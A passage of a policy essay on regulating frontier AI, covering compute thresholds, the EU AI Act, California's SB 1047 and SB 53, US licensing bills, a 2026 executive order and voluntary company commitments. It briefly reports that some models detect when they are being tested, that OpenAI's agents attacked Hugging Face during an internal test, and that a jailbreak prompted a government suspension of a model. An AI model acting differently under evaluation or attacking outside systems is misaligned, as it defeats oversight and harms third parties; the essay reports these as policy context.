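To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the regulator would have to lower it tenfold about every 25 months at the slower rate and every 15 months at the faster one. MIRI's 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in two and a half years at the slower rate, or about a year and a half at the faster one, which is why MIRI designed its treaty to stop the research. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

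Some models that were close to the frontier in 2025 are already below the European threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴. Unless the Commission designates them, these models are not subject to the stricter duties that apply to the older Llama 3 405B.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers after pre-training, has also weakened the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training in most language models. From around September 2024, new methods let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training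 could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Even under a rule that counts both stages, as the EU's does, the total would fall by about nine-tenths.

Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it at many useful tasks such as coding. If the earlier trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A freeze that allowed no run larger than GPT-4.5's would therefore have let OpenAI train GPT-5. Epoch also found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

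Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that precede it. OpenAI probably used more computing in total to develop GPT-5, because it ran more of these experiments. Epoch expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. But the closed frontier models of 2026 have no public compute estimates, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. The Commission may know, since companies above its threshold must send it their figures, but a supporter of a cap would have to trust what it says.

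A limit on training compute also doesn't cover the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, do better on hard problems when they use more compute to answer. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive checks. Their draft is meant to take effect before anyone trains such a model.

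In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The EU's guidelines add the large model's compute to the small one's, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This stops a company from getting under the threshold by distilling its own large model, but the rule is harder to apply when the large model belongs to a competitor that keeps its compute figures secret.

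### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that training compute identifies dangerous models imperfectly, but says regulators use it because it lets them pick out candidates easily and in advance. Heim and Koessler propose using the threshold as a first filter, after which regulators would test what a model can do before deciding what precautions to require. Regulators could add other measures, such as the number of users, to catch models that the filter misses, and they would also update the threshold.

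Updating the threshold has proved slow. The AI Act says that the Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher line to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models would probably cross the line within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026.

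It is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they let more small developers reach any given threshold, and many of those developers' models may be harmless. Heim and Koessler consider both reasons valid.

These mistakes do less harm with a filter than with a cap. If a harmless model crosses the EU's threshold, the company has to do some extra testing and paperwork, and it can contest the presumption. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the company could not train the model unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception, like those the draft suggests for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

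## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to make AI developers guard against catastrophes. Senate Bill 1047 used training compute as a first filter, much as the European Union does. It would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

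An inspector can count operations but has to judge whether a risk is unreasonable, so the bill needed a long list of definitions. Supporters and opponents spent most of the year arguing over them.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million; a state body could change the first number from 2027 | The same |
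| When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it | Never | After using 25 percent of the original compute, soon changed to 3 × 10²⁵ operations | After using 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million |
| Main standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or take precautions | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |

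### Which models the bill covered

As it stood in April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer operations if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". A fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. With this clause, the bill would have covered smaller and smaller models without anyone having to amend it.

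But the clause was hard to apply. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer would have had to compare a model it had not yet trained with a hypothetical one. The words "in 2024" also caused confusion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called them a drafting leftover that Wiener had agreed to remove. Removing them would have turned a fixed standard into a moving one, but they were still in the text two weeks later.

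In June Wiener dropped the performance clause and added a second condition, that the computing power had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. Small firms could now see that the bill did not apply to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, blamed the change on industry lobbying. He objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the law would now get weaker over time instead of stronger. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and if prices halved it would buy 2.9 × 10²⁶. The bill also left developers near the threshold to estimate the average price of cloud computing when training began.

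Later that month an Assembly committee gave a new state body the power to change the operations threshold, starting in 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that models trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day prove dangerous, while those trained with 10²⁶ might prove harmless. But the new body could not change the $100 million minimum training cost. Clark estimates that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $7 million, so lowering the threshold to that level would not have brought in any more models. The committee accepted that the legislature might have to lower the minimum cost.

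### Who answers for a modified model

Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can then fine-tune these "open" models (train them further on new data), which could make a safe model dangerous. Under the April version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible no matter how much training others had added.

The June text transferred responsibility to anyone who used more than 25 percent of the original compute, a change Mowshowitz called "The Big Fix". This rule meant the original developer had to tell others enough about its training run for them to work out whether they had passed the threshold. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

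Under the committee's own threshold, the original developer would have had to answer for modifications that used up to nearly a third as much compute as it had used itself, and the committee was not sure that this was possible. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance implied that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as many.

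In August Wiener added the condition that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents this as protection for the open-source community and stresses that no agency could change the figure. Calvin, who wrote it, was counsel to one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A start-up that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, which is a very clear rule.

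The amendment made the rest of the text less clear. In the version that the California Legislature passed, the original developer was responsible for "derivatives" of its model, but these included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a court might still have found that the original model had "materially enabled" any harm.

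### Critical harm

The final text listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other "grave harms" of comparable severity

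The last of these left the list open. Another difficulty was harm that would have happened without AI. Early versions counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this might exclude a robot's stabbing spree, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife.

The committee replaced the test with an exception for harm caused by publicly accessible information, and admitted that the exception was imperfect. In August Wiener narrowed it to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin explains that the exception would then not apply to a model that combined obscure virology papers into a recipe for a weapon. The change closed a gap, but a court would have had to decide what an ordinary person could reasonably find.

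### From certainty to reasonable care

Under the April version of the bill, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying before training that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer has to train a model before it can test it. The Chamber was right about this difficulty but wrong that it would prevent training, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it took the required precautions.

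The Assembly committee removed the exemption, which ended the confusion. But Mowshowitz considered the exemption the bill's best protection for harmless models, because a developer could have qualified just by pointing out that its model was weaker than one already known to be safe.

The bill still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. In August this became a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American accident law. Courts have long applied that standard, but a developer cannot be certain it has met it until a court rules. The final text listed four considerations, including how a company's safety plan compared with those of its rivals, but called them "relevant but not conclusive".

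The ban on dangerous releases, by contrast, became firmer. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee consulted Merriam-Webster, decided that "refrain" might only oblige developers to try, and changed it to "shall not".

Some of the bill's duties were much easier to check. The bill required each developer to write a safety plan specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company was following it. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined compliance every year, and the company would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The public could then have learned whether a company followed its plan, though whether the plan was good enough would still have been a question of reasonable care.

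In July, Anthropic had asked for the bill to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model", in which companies choose their own precautions and are held responsible for the results. The August amendments partly did this. Prosecutors could seek civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger, though they could still ask a court for an injunction. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For $100 million of compute, that is $10 million and then $30 million. Wiener also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Companies gained more freedom, but the main legal test of their conduct would now often come only after something had gone wrong.

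### Start-ups, open models and jail

Opponents told the public that the bill would crush start-ups, end open models and send developers to jail. All three claims had some basis in the bill's text, but that basis shrank as the bill was amended.

The claim that the bill would hurt start-ups became its opponents' weakest. After June, the only developers with duties under the bill were those that spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model, or used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered one. In August, Wiener narrowed the second group to those whose fine-tuning cost over $10 million. Opponents could still argue that start-ups would suffer indirectly if large companies stopped publishing models for them to build on. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "arbitrary obstacles".

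The bill was harder to apply to open models because it required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version defined this as stopping every copy in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Critics feared that developers would need a kill switch for models that strangers had already downloaded. Wiener first added an exclusion about licences, which the Chamber of Commerce found "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The final text instead limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The Assembly committee assured the open-source community that downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

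The clearer definition made the bill less protective, because a developer can't shut down copies outside its control. Mowshowitz thought the change exempted open models from a precaution they could not meet. But before releasing a very large open model, its developer still had to consider what others might do with it. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that this would make such models hard to develop in California, which was a reasonable worry about the few models above the threshold.

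Context Fund also warned that anyone who trained a large, expensive model in California would "incur criminal liability". The bill did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly stating something false, and the April text forgave good-faith mistakes about the exemption if the developer reported them and stopped using the model. Wiener deleted the perjury clause in August. According to Calvin, the existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would have applied instead.

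### The votes and the veto

The Senate had approved an early version of SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. In August the Assembly passed the bill by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. A press release on the final Senate vote gives 29 to 9. An encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives different counts for both votes, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

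The deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta expressed concerns and that OpenAI said regulation should be federal. The Assembly committee's list of opponents extended well beyond AI firms and included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain and still disliked parts of the auditing rules. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

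In his veto message, Newsom (2024) criticised the part of the bill that was easiest to check, its restriction to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face strict rules that would not apply to a small one making critical decisions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

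Newsom's was a reasonable objection, since compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. But the performance clause that Wiener dropped in June would have covered smaller models that performed as well as large ones. It would probably still have missed a specialised model with poor general scores. Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reason, and argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models.

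### Would a simpler bill have passed?

Much of the fight was about misunderstandings that simpler drafting could have prevented. Opponents drew a frightening claim from each of three provisions, the exemption, the shutdown clause and the perjury clause, and Wiener eventually removed or rewrote all three. By June the Assembly committee felt it had to list things the bill did not do, such as create a licensing system or ban models above a certain size. Anthropic moved from "support if amended" to cautious approval after several of its objections were met. A shorter bill without those clauses might have faced fewer opponents in the spring.

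Clearer wording does not seem to have won the bill more votes. It did best in May, when it was stricter and in some ways harder to understand, and it lost support in the Senate after months of clarification. By then far more people were paying attention to it, so the vote counts don't show the effect of the wording alone. Some of the most powerful opponents also had objections that no redrafting could meet, such as OpenAI's preference for federal rules. And Newsom attacked the threshold, which was already a plain number. Simpler wording would probably have improved the debate, but it seems unlikely to have changed the governor's mind while the bill still held developers responsible for preventing disasters.

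### The laws that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he had criticised, and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He evidently found a size threshold acceptable when it triggered lighter requirements.

SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It contains no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk,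 and no shutdown requirement. It also does not require the annual independent audit that SB 1047 would have introduced.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The approach came from a group of academics and other experts, convened by Newsom, that recommended "trust but verify". The Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, but legislators expanded the bill afterward, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

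New York came closer to keeping the stronger duty. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

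These duties are easier to check because most of them concern documents and dates. Anyone can look for a company's safety framework on its website, and a regulator can compare the date of an incident report with the date the company learned of the incident. Finding out whether a company follows its framework is harder and may depend on a whistleblower. Each company also writes its own framework and can be fined for breaking it, which gives it a reason to promise less. A prosecutor could have argued under SB 1047 that a weak plan showed a lack of reasonable care, but under SB 53 a company can publish a modest plan, follow it and obey the law, even if its model is dangerous.

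## Licensing and approval before release

California's SB 53 lets a company release almost any frontier model, provided it publishes a safety framework and follows it. Under a licensing law, the company could not release a model until a regulator had examined the model, or the company itself, and given permission.

A demand for licensing before release is about as clear as "no tests in the atmosphere". A regulator either grants a licence or does not, and with a public register anyone could check. But the demand does not specify what a company must show to get the licence, so a regulator who approved every application would satisfy it. To know whether licensing had made them safer, supporters would have to understand what the regulator measured, and there is no agreement yet on what a regulator should measure for AI.

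Much of the early push for licensing in Congress came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He thought a threshold based on compute would be the easiest to set, but that a list of dangerous capabilities might be better.

That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. An inspector could confirm that a company had a testing programme, but the framework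 set no result that a model had to achieve. Altman later turned against the idea, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a full bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill, US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This protects companies from a regulator who keeps lowering the threshold, but the threshold would probably go out of date.

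The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting both duties, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Ten weeks of the minimum fine would equal the computing cost of a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Jack Clark roughly estimates at $70 million.

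Under the bill, the department would test a model for "adverse AI incidents" and give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the model would not have to pass. A developer that had cooperated fully could release it even if the report was alarming. The bill also does not specify whether the developer must wait for the report, or how quickly the department must finish it. Officials could therefore let a company release its model the day after signing up, or argue that the company had not "participated" until the tests were over.

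Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, argues that the duty to provide information and the fines amount to regulation in practice, and that the scheme would certainly expand. The bill does point that way, since within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

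The list of incidents shows how hard it would have been to define a pass mark. It includes threats to critical infrastructure, but also "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory test of a single model could measure. One definition of loss of control, another item on the list, is a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this includes minor errors, such as a chatbot writing four paragraphs when asked for three.

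S. 2938 defines superintelligence separately, without any number. A system would qualify if it had, or someone could easily give it, all of three characteristics:

- it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals
- it can match or exceed human performance in most domains
- it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control

The bill does not forbid such a system. The department would only help Congress judge whether one was likely to arise and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalization. The fines depend instead on the bill's other definition, which an engineer can check by calculation.

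Supporters would also have had trouble following the results, because the tests would be classified and the bill sends the individual reports to the developers. Blumenthal, however, said the bill would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI while avoiding many of the pitfalls, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

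### How drugs and reactors got their tests

People who want AI licensing often point to how medicines are approved. In May 2026, when the White House was considering a clearance scheme, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared it to review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The FDA's current tests for new drugs developed over decades. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the agency had not objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug worked and to wait for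 the agency's explicit approval before selling it. In 1970 the agency set out in detail what counted as an "adequate and well-controlled" study.

Even then, regulators could measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to heart attack survivors because these patients often die of an irregular heartbeat. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose full results appeared in 1991, found that the drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Of the 755 patients taking the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

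Reactor licensing took a similar course. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required regulators to protect public health and safety but did not specify how safe a reactor had to be. At the end of 1973, regulators set a rule that emergency cooling systems must keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) in a simulated loss of coolant. They could defend that figure because engineers understood how the metal reacts with steam as it heats up. Regulators adopted overall safety goals in 1986, after the United States had licensed most of its reactors. One goal was that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living nearby.

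In both histories, governments started licensing long before they had good tests, which helps the case for AI licensing. But heart attacks and overheated fuel rods were recognisable events, so researchers could work backwards to find what predicted them. They cannot do this for the disasters people fear most from AI, because those have not happened.

### What an AI test would measure

A regulator could test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Success at the task would be good evidence of danger, but failure would be weaker evidence of safety, because another tester might get more out of the model with better tools or instructions, and some models can now detect when someone is testing them.

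Such tests also become outdated quickly. In November 2023 researchers published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A system based on GPT-4 scored 39 percent on it. Ten months later OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten experts with doctorates on a subset of the questions. A regulator who relied on one exam for as long as the FDA has relied on controlled trials would soon be unable to tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

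A regulator could instead test the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help, but this is difficult, partly for statistical reasons. If testers try *n* independent requests and none gets a dangerous answer, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials. At a rate of one in a million, a model that answers 100 million requests a day could still give 100 dangerous answers a day. The calculation also applies only if users ask at random, but an attacker keeps searching for a request that works.

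The government could instead ask whether a new model is more dangerous than those already on sale. This avoids defining "safe", but each approval makes the next one easier. Ten models could each be slightly riskier than the last and all pass, even though the regulator would have rejected the tenth if it had come first.

### Thirty days, if the company agrees

The White House dropped the idea of mandatory clearance. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that invites companies to share powerful models with the government before releasing them. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes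 mandatory licensing.

The main dispute was over the length of the review. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14. The final text says "up to 30 days" before a company gives the model to other trusted partners. Because this is a maximum and participation is voluntary, a company could share its model for just an afternoon or decline to share it at all.

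Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block releases. Whichever view is right, outsiders have little they can check. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration finalized the details in early August without disclosing the testing metrics or the start date. The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

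### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the US government issued an export-control directive requiring the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from that model and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

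The public account of the reasons comes mostly from the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics, but that the company understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It also says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a method that worked broadly.

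*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the method as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic argued that other companies' models could do the same, and that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government had published no standard to check the claim against. Although everyone could see that the models were unavailable, outsiders could not tell whether they had failed a reasonable test. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

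### Objections to licensing

Licensing can protect the companies it regulates from competition. When Altman asked for it in 2023, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete, since they have fewer lawyers and less money for testing. A high compute threshold addresses part of this concern, because a firm that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can also afford the administrative costs. But S. 2938 would also cover anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, and it does not define "substantially". A small firm that fine-tuned a very large open model might have to join the program or face the same minimum fine as Google.

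Officials could also use approval to punish a company they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about the June order, which gives the government a role in choosing which partners get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes his warning of "potential weaponization" and notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but a court would also need a test to apply when deciding an appeal.

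Another objection is delay. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, reportedly warned the president that even the voluntary order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. A fixed review period does less harm than it seems to. If a company finishes a model every four months and each one waits 30 days, the public still gets a new model every four months, one month later than before. Reviews with no deadline are a more serious problem, because the waits can lengthen and companies cannot plan around them.

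Supporters of licensing especially want regulators to check open models before release, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. But the developer would have to show that the model was safe even after other people had removed its safeguards, and perhaps no capable open model could pass.

Licensing at release may also come too late. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on unapproved release would not stop a company from using a model internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack.

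### Licensing the assessors

Under other proposals, the government would approve the people who examine AI models rather than the models themselves. SB 813, a 2025 California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but an early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. The public could use it to check whether an auditor was registered, but not to judge the quality of an audit.

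In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, the bill would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

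Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it judged unsafe and let companies appeal to a federal court. Stan (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Anthropic has also called for mandatory rules, and news emerged in October that it had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a model could be blocked if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department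 could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's threshold is more exact than SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", but its numbers refer to predicted harm. Investigators can count deaths after a disaster, but before one, a judge would have to choose between experts who disagreed about what a model might do.

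| Proposal | Can a company release a model if officials do nothing? | Ground for stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence (2023) | No | Safety standards that an agency would write |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Yes, if it has joined the program and handed over what officials requested | Failure to cooperate |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Yes | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yes | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
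| Senate draft (September 2026) | Yes | The government judges the model unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Yes | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm |

When a test is inconclusive, a model stays off the market if it needs a licence, but goes on sale if the regulator only has the power to block it. Since most tests of AI are inconclusive, this difference may matter more than the wording of the standard. The 1938 drug law was closer to a power to block, and Congress took 24 years to turn it into a requirement for approval.

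*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act after the Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes include audits of AI systems that help build new models, but not a licensing requirement. A stricter bill on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would in practice require a licence, by pausing advanced development until a new federal agency had a process for reviewing models.

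## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

California can fine a company for breaking its own published safety plan. Most of the safety promises AI companies have made since 2023 carry no such penalty, so the main consequence of breaking one is public embarrassment. Critics can embarrass a company this way only if they can show that it broke its word, and the wording of many promises makes this difficult.

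In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments negotiated by President Biden's administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which lists the commitments, sets no deadlines. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

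In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed a second set of promises. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does contain a deadline. By the next summit, held in France in February 2025, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks.

| Promise | What an outsider can look for | Deadline |
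|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | A document on the company's website | February 2025 |
| Publish a report on every significant new model (White House) | A document for each release | None |
| Reward people who report weaknesses (White House) | A public programme with rules | None |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats (White House) | Nothing, unless the company describes it | None |
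| "Prioritize" research on risks to society (White House) | No agreed evidence | None |
| Assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate" (Seoul) | No agreed evidence | None |
| Not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above a set threshold (Seoul) | A cancelled project, if the company announces it | None |

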